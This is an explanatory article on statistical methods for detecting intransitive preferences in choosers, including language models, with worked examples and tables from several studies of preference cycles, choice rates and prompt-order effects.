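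Preferences can be transitive even when no set of scores fits them. In a case derived from an example in the 2024 paper, a chooser rates A above B by 2 points and B above C by 2, but A above C by only 1. No scores can produce these differences, because the first two imply a gap of 4 between A and C. Yet the ranking A, B, C fits every choice. The residual test therefore checks a stricter condition than transitivity, and researchers who claim to have found cycles still need to show that the choices form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

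### How much more the residual test detects

In one simulation, Singh and Davidov hid two overlapping cycles among 30 options and drew ten noisy answers for each pair. All three tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Counting circular triads by majority answer | 0.078 |
| Counting triads whose graded answers don't add up | 0.496 |
| Residuals from fitted scores | 0.818 |

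The triad count detected real cycles hardly more often than it raised false alarms. If the options are otherwise equally good, noise alone makes roughly a quarter of the 4,060 triads circular, so two more are impossible to notice. The triad count's disadvantage is probably smaller when the rest of the ranking is clear, because chance then produces few circular triads to mask the real ones.

If researchers know in advance which triads to check, a test that targets those triads can be even more powerful. With three weaker cycles, such a test had a power of 0.709, compared with 0.366 for the residual test. But when the cycles were twice as strong and researchers guessed the wrong triads, the targeted test had a power of only 0.348, compared with 0.996 for the residual test.

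Asking about some pairs more often than others can also hide a cycle. In another simulation, some pairs had 10 or 20 answers and the rest had at most five, with a single weak cycle among the well-sampled pairs. The test over all pairs detected the cycle 10.7% of the time, but summing the residuals over only the pairs with at least 10 answers raised the power to 67.8%. This works only if the well-sampled pairs contain the cycle.

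### When cycles are too scattered to find

The residual test has trouble detecting a few cycles scattered among many options. Each separate cycle adds a fixed amount to the total, but the random variation in the total grows in proportion to the number of options. Singh and Davidov prove that if the number of cycles grows more slowly than the number of options, the test eventually can't detect them. Their approximate power formula implies that, with ten answers per pair and cycles as strong as the noise, 95% power requires about 11 separate cycles among 100 options and 22 among 200. With 200 options, the test needs 199,000 answers.

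One way around this is to test only a small group of suspicious options and use the others to estimate the noise. Singh and Davidov simulated designs with one answer per pair, in which six known suspects contained four overlapping cycles. As the number of options rose from 30 to 200, power fell from 0.55 to 0.42 when half of all pairs were compared, and from 0.43 to 0.31 when a third were. All four cycles shared one comparison, which was therefore by far the most inconsistent. Power was probably close to one half and one third because the designs had those chances of including that comparison.

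Researchers rarely know the suspects in advance, and Singh and Davidov warn that finding them may be as hard as detecting the inconsistency. Earlier data may not help much in finding them. Singh and Davidov found inconsistency in each of nine professional basketball seasons, but when they used one season's cyclic teams as the suspects for the next, the test rejected consistency between 2% and 70% of the time. Researchers who choose suspects and test them on the same answers will also get too many false alarms.

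All these power figures are for graded answers with bell-shaped noise, but most tests of language models record only which option the model chose. For such binary answers, Singh and Davidov suggest fitting a Bradley–Terry model and comparing, for each pair, how often one option beat the other with how often the fitted model predicts it would. They say this worked in preliminary experiments, but they don't consider it fully satisfactory because it ignores the binary nature of the data, and they leave better tests as an open problem. Researchers who can read a language model's answer probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did, could convert them to log-odds and treat those as graded answers. They would still need to word each question several ways to estimate the noise, and to simulate their own study design to find the power.

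## Telling inconsistent preferences from noisy answers

A chooser with a clear ranking can still produce a circular triad by answering carelessly. Suppose a chooser ranks A above B and B above C but follows that ranking on only 60% of answers, with independent errors. Its answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C and C over A takes one error, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%.
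- B over A, C over B and A over C takes two errors, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%.

If the chooser follows its ranking with probability p on each pair, the probabilities of the two possible cycles add up to p(1 − p). Here, 24% of single passes over the three pairs end in a cycle.

Now suppose the chooser has no ranking and chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. Its three answers form a cycle if they all follow these tendencies or all go against them, which has probability 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. A cycle is only 1.17 times as likely from this chooser as from the one with a ranking, so one answer per pair barely helps distinguish intransitivity from noise.

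The gap is much wider when choosers are more reliable. At 90% reliability, the chooser with a ranking produces a cycle 9% of the time and the chooser with a loop 73% of the time. But researchers who ask each question once don't know how reliable the chooser is. A 9% cycle rate across many triads could come from a chooser with a ranking and a 10% error rate on every question. It could also come from a chooser that has a real loop in one triad out of eight, which it follows with 90% reliability, and makes no errors on the other seven.

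Asking each question twice helps tell these apart. If errors are independent and occur at rate e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). The chooser with errors everywhere would change 18% of its answers, and the other about 2%.

### Transitivity for choice rates

With repeated questions, each pair has a choice rate instead of a single answer. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion", a line that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) quote in *Transitivity of preferences*. Let P(A,B) be the probability of choosing A when the options are A and B. Researchers have turned transitivity into a condition on these rates in several ways:

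- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A,C) is at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.
- Triangle inequalities: P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most 1, however we label the three options.

Weak stochastic transitivity describes a chooser that has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that the chooser errs least on options far apart in the ranking.

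The triangle inequalities hold for a chooser that draws a ranking at random for each answer and follows it without error. If A is above B in 90% of the draws, and B is above C in 90%, then both hold in at least 80% of the draws. A is above C in all of those, so P(A,C) must be at least 0.8. In a commentary on the study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) contrast this mixture of rankings, where preferences vary and responses are error-free, with weak stochastic transitivity, where preferences are fixed and responses are noisy.

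A chooser can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) meet weak stochastic transitivity but violate a triangle inequality. The 60% loop violates weak stochastic transitivity, but a mixture of rankings can produce it. This happens if the chooser draws from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability on 60% of answers, and from all six possible rankings with equal probability on the rest. A loop in the choice rates therefore doesn't prove that the chooser ever had intransitive preferences.

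### How much each condition rules out

The choice rates for three pairs can be plotted as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Cutting each side at 1/2 gives eight smaller cubes, one for each pattern of majority answers. Two of these patterns are cycles, which weak stochastic transitivity rules out, so it allows 3/4 of the cube's volume.

The triangle inequalities require P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) to lie between 1 and 2. This cuts off two opposite corners of the cube, each a pyramid with a volume of 1/6, and leaves 2/3 of the cube.

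Strong stochastic transitivity allows 1/4 of the total volume. In each of the six small cubes without a cycle, it requires the rate of choosing the top option over the bottom one to be the largest of the three rates, which is true in a third of that cube's volume.

| Condition, three options | Share of possible rates that meet it | Most that meeting it can raise the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 3/4 | 1.33 times |
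| Triangle inequalities | 2/3 | 1.5 times |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 1/4 | 4 times |

The comparison in the last column is with a chooser whose rates are equally likely to be anywhere in the cube. Most such rates meet a permissive condition, so researchers would learn little from seeing it met, even if they knew the rates exactly after unlimited repeats.

Rates near 50% are even easier to fit. If every rate lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the three rates around any loop sum to between 1 and 2, so the triangle inequalities always hold. Coin-flip choices fit a mixture of rankings perfectly. Weak stochastic transitivity can also hold despite many cycles. A chooser that always picks A over B and B over C, but flips a coin between A and C, satisfies it even though half of its passes are circular.

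Budget tests have the same weakness when researchers apply them to a population. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether a population of rational consumers with varying tastes could have produced observed spending. When two budgets cross, part of each lies inside the other, and the shares of people choosing from those two parts must add up to at most 1. In the earlier example with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), uniform random spenders choose from that part 1/3 of the time on each budget. The sum is 2/3, so a population of them passes, even though one in nine violates GARP.

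Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that random procedures for choosing among three options produce transitive answers with fairly high probability. A small number of cycles therefore doesn't prove that someone has fixed transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky built his 1969 experiment to produce cycles. His participants chose between gambles such as these:

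| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The chances of winning look almost the same for neighboring gambles, so a person may ignore the difference and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. The difference in chances between A and E is hard to ignore, so the same person may choose E over A. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. A person following it compares the options on one attribute and turns to the next only if the difference is too small to matter.

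Tversky picked eight people because they had leaned toward this pattern in a preliminary session, and he showed each person every pair of gambles twenty times. He concluded that most of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical test, and in their reanalysis only one person's violation was significant.

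Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities. An indifferent person, whose true rates are all exactly 50%, satisfies them but will still show a cycle about a quarter of the time. A fair test therefore has to check whether the observed rates lie further outside the allowed region than chance would put them, even if the true rates were on its boundary. Tversky's reference distribution didn't account for that boundary. *Multibridge* (2023), which presents software for testing predictions of this kind, notes that standard tests compare proportions with exact values, so they don't suit theories that predict only how proportions are ordered. Statisticians call tests designed for such predictions order-constrained.

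Regenwetter and colleagues then questioned whether weak stochastic transitivity was the right condition. A mixture of transitive rankings can violate it, as the 60% loop does, so they tested whether choices were consistent with such a mixture instead. They found that data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied the triangle inequalities to fifteen choices for each of ten pairs to separate changeable preferences from intransitive ones.

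A good fit is stronger evidence when the condition rules out more of the possible choice rates. With five options, a mixture of rankings allows about 5% of them, so a good fit is fairly good evidence that the rates aren't arbitrary. It is not evidence against coin-flipping, because choosing each option in a pair half the time also fits a mixture of rankings.

### Weighing a condition with a Bayes factor

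A significance test can reject transitivity but can't support it. A Bayes factor can do both. It compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, here a transitivity condition and an unconstrained model that allows any rates. Researchers can calculate it in four steps:

1. Treat all combinations of choice rates as equally likely, and find the share that meets the condition. For weak stochastic transitivity with five options, this is 120/1,024, or 11.7%.
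2. Update the rates with the observed answers.
3. Draw many combinations from the updated distribution, and find the share that meets the condition now.
4. Divide the updated share by the original one.

If every updated combination meets the condition, the factor reaches its maximum of 1/0.117 = 8.53, and collecting more repeats can't raise it further. Evidence against the condition has no such limit, because the share of updated combinations that meet it can fall to almost zero.

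Suppose a chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each on 12 of 20 repeats. The factor for weak stochastic transitivity is 0.62, which is hardly evidence against it. The factor for the triangle inequalities is about 1.35. If the chooser instead makes each of these choices on 18 of 20 repeats, the factor for weak stochastic transitivity drops to about 0.0004. Twenty repeats per pair can therefore reveal a strong loop but give little evidence about a weak one.

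Brown and colleagues used this method to reanalyze the data from the study they were commenting on, in which 30 people chose twenty times between each pair of five lotteries. The original researchers had scored everyone on an index of their own and classified 18 people as intransitive. Of those 18, the Bayes factors favored a model that allows intransitivity for six people and a mixture of transitive rankings for three. For the other nine, the evidence was too weak to choose. (One person whom the index had not flagged was best described by a model that allows intransitivity.)

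Brown and colleagues counted a Bayes factor above about 3.16 as strong evidence. The factor for weak stochastic transitivity can't exceed 1.33 with three options or 2.67 with four. Strong support for it therefore requires more than four options, because repeating the same comparisons doesn't raise these limits.

### Repeats that depend on each other

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected to the assumption that a person draws a new preference for every choice. People may hold one preference for a while and then change their minds. Their repeated answers would then depend on one another, and the choice rates could hide what happened. The following choosers show how badly rates can mislead:

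| Chooser | Rate for each step around the loop | Circular passes | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one ranking (ABC, BCA or CAB) for a whole pass | 67% | 0% | Fails | Meets |
| Draws one of those rankings anew for each question | 67% | 33% | Fails | Meets |
| Has a real loop and errs on a third of answers | 67% | 33% | Fails | Meets |
| Alternates between a loop and its reverse | 50% | 100% | Meets | Meets |

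The chooser in the last row passes both tests although it is never transitive, while the one in the first row fails a test although it is always transitive. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at which answers occurred together in each pass through the questions.

Birnbaum favored true-and-error models, in which a person has one set of true preferences during a session and errs independently on each answer. Repeating questions within a session shows how often the person errs, and comparing sessions shows whether the true preferences changed. In 2012 he proposed a check on the independence assumption in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*. The test counts how many answers change between each pair of repetitions. If a person's preferences drift, some pairs will match closely and others will differ a lot, so the counts will vary more than they would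 if the answers were independent.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that these tests had unknown false-alarm rates and gave different results when repeated on the same person. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, noted that Cha, Choi and colleagues had conceded his main point, that methods based on choice rates misdiagnose his hypothetical examples.

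There is good evidence that people's repeated choices aren't interchangeable. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, showed 308 people the same fifteen menus of lotteries five times without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% chose in line with a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. Pooling all five rounds would mix early confusion with later, more settled preferences.

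### What counts as a repeat for a language model

Birnbaum's objection is much weaker for a language model that answers each question in a new conversation. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so repeated calls with the same prompt and settings are independent, but only if the provider doesn't change the model during the experiment.

Putting several questions in one conversation removes this advantage. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, had language models choose between gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later experiment. They used five sets of five gambles in six formats, which gave 30 tests per model. For twelve of the models, adding their ten most recent choices before each question reduced the average number of tests that met weak stochastic transitivity from 22.7 to 11.1. Across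 ten question orders, the number of tests on which one model satisfied the triangle inequalities ranged from 0 to 30.

Even in separate conversations, researchers partly control how noisy the answers are. A setting called temperature determines how far a model strays from its most likely answer. If p is the probability of an answer at temperature 1, then at temperature T its log-odds are

ln(p/(1 − p)) / T

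A low temperature pushes the probability toward 0% or 100%, and a high one toward 50%. The table applies this to the two choosers from the start of the section.

| Temperature | Answers that follow the tendency | Cycles, chooser with a ranking | Cycles, chooser with a loop | Sum around the loop (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 10% | 69% | 2.65 |
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 28% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 55% | 25% | 26% | 1.65 |

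The chooser with a loop satisfies the triangle inequalities at temperatures 1 and 2 but violates them at 0.2, although only the temperature has changed. Lowering the temperature makes a loop much easier to detect. But at temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so twenty repeats of one prompt amount to a single observation.

Researchers can also skip the repeats and read the model's probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did. Song and colleagues asked 20 open-weight models to answer "1" or "2" and recorded the probability of each as the first token (piece of text) of the answer. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged over both orders of the gambles. This gives the exact choice rate for a given prompt, with no sampling error, so researchers can check the inequalities directly.

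As the table would suggest, the average number of tests that satisfied the triangle inequalities rose from 25.2 out of 30 at temperature 0.2 to 28.1 at temperature 2, while the results for weak stochastic transitivity hardly changed. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to choice rates moving toward 50% rather than to greater coherence. Weak stochastic transitivity was stable because temperature can't move a probability across 50%, although it can occasionally do this to an average over two orders. Averaging also pulls rates toward 50% when a model tends to pick whichever gamble comes first, which makes the triangle inequalities easier to satisfy for a reason unrelated to preferences.

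The loops that remained can't be sampling noise. Song and colleagues found that 330 of 6,000 triads were circular, and 222 of those ran in the direction Tversky's rule predicts. Qwen 3 30B produced 54 of the 222, but 14 of the 20 models had more loops in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

First-token probabilities aren't reliably available for many commercial models, which is one reason Song and colleagues left those models out. These probabilities are also a poor fit for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning already written, and another run might lead to the opposite choice. Each repeat with these models therefore has to generate the reasoning again. For any model, an exact rate for one prompt doesn't show how the rate changes with the wording.

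### Seven models and 50 options

Chawla and colleagues used repeated sampling at a much larger scale. They used sets of 50 options and asked models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people in its path a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, and the models answered each version several times.

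They tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers:

1. Calculate each option's average win rate against all the others, and sort the options by it.
2. For every three options in that order, check how far the win rate of the top option over the bottom one falls short of the larger of the other two rates. Average these shortfalls, counting any surplus as zero.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the win rate for each pair from the difference between the two options' average win rates. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.
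4. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair, and calculate the average shortfall in each.
5. Reject the single ranking if the real shortfall is larger than almost all the simulated ones.

They repeated the test within each combination of wording and order to check whether pooling different prompts had caused the near-universal rejections, and the rejections persisted. The excess in the table is the real shortfall minus the simulated average, reported as the median over the eight combinations.

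| Model | Excess, car dilemmas (percentage points) | Rankings fitted, car dilemmas | Excess, cities (percentage points) | Rankings fitted, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 (poor convergence) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
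| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The test can reject a single ranking even when the inconsistency is small, as it does for Qwen 3.6 on cities, where the excess is 0.02 percentage points. Each model ran at its own default temperature, so differences between models may partly reflect temperature.

### What the rejections rule out

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity when every option has a fixed score and the chooser adds independent noise from the same distribution to each. Chawla and colleagues describe models of this kind, but write that all random utility models satisfy the condition. Economists usually define random utility more broadly. Dohmen and Gerasimou, for example, define it as any probability distribution over strict rankings, which includes mixtures of rankings that can violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

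A model with a single fixed ranking can also fail strong stochastic transitivity if its estimates are noisier for some options than for others. Suppose a model's population estimates are precise for cities A and B but vague for C. We give the cities scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and add bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and B and 5 for C. The model then picks A over B almost every time, B over C 54% of the time and A over C 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick A over C almost every time. Its choice rates still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

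The rejections therefore rule out one ranking with equal noise on every option. The answers could still come from a single ranking with unequal noise, a mixture of rankings, or preferences that really do loop. Some of the violations don't seem to be explained by unequal noise alone. When choosing whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

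Chawla and colleagues favor a mixture model with up to five rankings, each with its own scores and its own share of coin-flip answers. A random draw selects the ranking used for each answer. The "rankings fitted" in the table are an effective number, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. To check for overfitting, they left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those answers from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on isotopes and car dilemmas and little or no gain on cities and jokes.

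The mixture's better predictions support it as a description of some models, but several results count against it as a general explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and option set, the fitted mixture had exactly one ranking, even though the test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise. OLMo's excess on isotopes was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study, but its fitted number of rankings was 1.0, so something other than a mixture must explain that inconsistency.

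The high counts are also uncertain. DeepSeek and OLMo both have counts of 4.9, almost at the limit of five, which could mean that the fitted model needed more rankings or was approximating some other pattern. Chawla and colleagues report that the method recovered up to four rankings well in tests on artificial data but did worse with five. Four of the 28 fits had convergence problems, so the estimation algorithm may not have settled on a reliable answer.

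The city results suggest that some of the fitted rankings reflect confusion about particular options. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Of the triads that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triads. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the competing values in the moral dilemmas. They acknowledge that the fitted rankings have not been independently validated, and that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture of rankings.

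The fitted mixture uses only how often each option beat each other option, and models with quite different habits could produce the same win counts, like the choosers with identical 67% rates. The triangle inequalities provide a more direct check. Any mixture of rankings must satisfy them, including the noisy mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, so if a model's rates clearly violate them, no mixture can explain its choices. With 50 options, satisfying the inequalities doesn't prove that a mixture can explain the choices, because they are a complete test only for up to five options.

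## Choosing options and prompts that could expose a violation

A comparison graph with many closed triads can still produce almost no circular ones if the options are too unequal. Suppose a chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model, ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the better of two neighbors 95% of the time. Odds multiply along the ranking in this model, so odds of 19 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 361 to 1 for A over C. Each of the two possible cycles then has a probability of about 0.25%, so about 0.5% of triads are circular.

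| Better neighbor wins | Best beats worst | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.02% |

Mazeika and colleagues estimated cycle rates below 1% for their largest models. The chooser in the table gets below 1% once the better neighbor wins about 93% of the time. A low rate over a list as varied as theirs may therefore show mainly that the outcomes were easy to tell apart. (The 1/n² fall in the cycle rate along an extended scale has the same cause.)

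An incoherent chooser can also appear coherent when comparisons are easy. Suppose a chooser gives A, B and C equally spaced scores, but in each pair an irrelevant factor adds one point to an option picked at random. If neighboring scores are more than one point apart, the extra point never changes a choice, so there are no cycles. If they are less than one point apart, a quarter of triads are circular. Eleven separate triads would have 96% power to detect this chooser with closely spaced options, but none with widely spaced ones.

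Language models behave much like this. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For seven of the models, they swapped the order of the two portfolios and counted how often the model picked the same position in the prompt both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened 14% of the time when the higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the portfolios were chosen to be about equally attractive. Researchers who used only the first kind of pair would have concluded that position didn't matter.

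### Finding close options and real trade-offs

One way to find near-equal options is to run a broad pilot, estimate which options the model rates about equally, and collect new answers on those. Buchanan and Foster describe a two-stage design of this kind for estimating risk aversion, but they used the same menus for every model so that they could compare models. The information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first option, so an answer is about five times as informative when p is 50% as when it is 95%.

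A coherent but noisy chooser also produces more cycles when options are nearly equal, so researchers need repeated answers, or the model's exact probabilities, to find out which option the model favors. If the model picks its favored option 75% of the time, the majority of nine answers will match that preference 95% of the time. At 60%, the same reliability takes about 65 answers.

Trade-offs are another source of hard comparisons. If A beats B on every attribute and B beats C on every attribute, a chooser can get all three comparisons right without weighing one attribute against another. In Tversky's gambles, by contrast, a better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) built trade-offs for language models involving things such as shutdown, deletion, oversight, loss of computing power and leisure time.

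### Seven-step ladders against a fixed alternative

Researchers can also write better and worse versions of one outcome and compare each version with the same alternative. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A+ to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. One ladder runs from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt.

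Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the ladder option won as it improved. A curve passes if the win rate never falls. In one example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

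Across 16 model configurations, seven of them with reasoning switched on, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, meaning they contained no reversals. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. Even if all the errors were between neighboring steps, the models got fewer than 10% of those comparisons wrong.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
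|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Pass rates depend on how far apart the options are in value, as well as on the model's coherence. If a model would rather save the alligator than produce any amount of happiness, the happiness option's win rate is zero at every step and the curve passes. At least 22% of Opus 4.6's curves passed without a significant upward trend, so its top score partly reflects fixed statements that were much better or worse than every step on the ladder. GLM-4.5 Hybrid had almost the same pass rate, but far more of its curves had a significant upward trend, which is stronger evidence of coherence.

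A reversal can produce a cycle in the majority choices only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it. If the rate falls from 90% to 85%, both steps still beat the fixed statement, so a ranking fits the majority choices. If the model also prefers the higher step to the lower one, that fall violates strong but not weak stochastic transitivity. The pass rate doesn't distinguish falls across 50% from small dips. Many of the falls were probably small, because the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation on average.

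Small dips could also come from sampling noise. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with win rates that rise from 10% to 90%. If these were a model's true rates and its 20 answers were independent, the observed curve would fail more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of this noise, but the repeated answers may then amount to little more than one observation per order.

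The base model's low score may reflect finer measurement as much as a lack of coherence. The researchers read its choice rates from its probabilities, where a drop of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to fail a curve. With 20 sampled answers, the smallest possible drop is normally five percentage points.

Confounded ladders, in which some steps change more than the intended property, are less of a problem. If a model itself picks the higher step over the lower one, a reversal conflicts with that choice whatever else changed between the steps. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders for confounded steps and rated every step clean in only nine, so most of the 100 ladders in the experiment had an inconclusive result on this check.

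Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, most of all for Nano (from 25.3% to 58.2%), but lowered it for GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues found more reversals on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives and species, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The religion result comes from a single ladder, and the personal freedom result from three.

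### Scoring only the triads that form a chain

The transitivity scores in Buchanan and Foster's study look much better than the ladder results. They range from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models. The study's text gives the bottom of the range as 0.957, which leaves out Claude 4.5 Haiku. But the scores cover only the closed triads in which the first two answers form a chain, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, or that B beats A and C beats B. The score is the share of these triads in which the third answer fits the chain.

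Every circular triad contains such a chain, so the filter removes only triads that aren't circular. This raises the cycle rate:

cycle rate among scored triads = cycle rate among all triads / share of triads scored

Random choice produces a chain half the time, so 50% of the scored triads are circular rather than 25%. Random choice would therefore give a transitivity score of 0.5.

The size of the increase depends partly on which option researchers label B. If B is the best or worst of the three, a chooser with a ranking never produces a chain. With random labels, only a third of its triads count, so a true cycle rate of 1% is measured as almost 3%. In one model that Buchanan and Foster trained to be more cautious about risk, 5 of 120 scored triads were circular, or 4.2%. Across all 180 triads in the design, the rate was 2.8%. Researchers who use this filter should report how many triads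 they scored and compare the cycle rate among them with 50%.

The scores are also averages over both orders, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model's choices were transitive in either order. In a third of the comparisons, one portfolio was better on both attributes, which made the choice easy.

### Whether hard options exaggerate the problem

Hand-picked options make a model's cycle rate look higher than it is in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of the triads that come up in practice involve close options, and 10% of those are circular, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.6%, and a test made up only of close options would overstate it about 17 times. To estimate the ordinary rate, researchers need a random sample of the choices the model actually faces.

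The claim that a model has coherent preferences also covers hard choices. A random sample of 200 triads from the example would contain about one circular triad, which researchers could easily dismiss as a slip. They need to test the hard options to find out whether there is a pattern. Hard options also matter in practice. Buchanan and Foster point out that someone who delegates a decision between competing goals hands over a trade-off that has no correct answer. And anyone trying to exploit a model with a Dutch book would choose deals that serve that purpose, not a random sample.

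Cycles among near-equal options do the least harm, since a model that barely prefers one option to another should give up little to swap them. A cycle that the model follows on nearly every repeat is much more worrying than one in which every choice is close to a 50/50 split. The fairest report gives separate cycle rates for a random sample and for the hard set, and explains how the researchers chose the hard set.

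### Seven moral principles in two orders

Prompts can matter as much as options. Wasson and colleagues tested five models, with reasoning switched off, on one-sentence violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one violation, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats; in another, a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. They sorted the violations by severity into six blocks, each with one violation of every principle. Each model compared all 21 pairs in every block, once in each order, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in total.

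Each choice rate was read from the model's first-token probabilities, and every set was tested in three ways. The single-order test, weak stochastic transitivity, checks whether one ranking fits the model's majority choice on every pair. The 90% criterion requires the model to follow one ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair. The mixture test checks whether some mixture of rankings could produce the rates.

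| Model | Single order fits (of 12) | 90% criterion met (of 12) | Mixture fits (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

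A single ranking fit far more often than the 0.24% expected from random probabilities, but most of the rankings were weak and depended heavily on which violation came first. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the triads that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 blocks (87%). Of the four stable blocks, only two kept the same full ranking, both from GPT-5.2, and the other two kept the same transitivity violations.

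The 87% figure counts changes of any size. In GPT-5.2's first block, only authority and sanctity swapped places. In Grok's first block and the fifth blocks of Gemini and Llama, the choices fit a ranking with the options in either order, but the two rankings were nearly reversed, differing on 20 of the 21 pairs. For those 20 pairs, the model must have picked the option in the same position both times. Grok's only set to meet the 90% criterion is among these, and a test in a single order would have classified it as a firm moral ranking.

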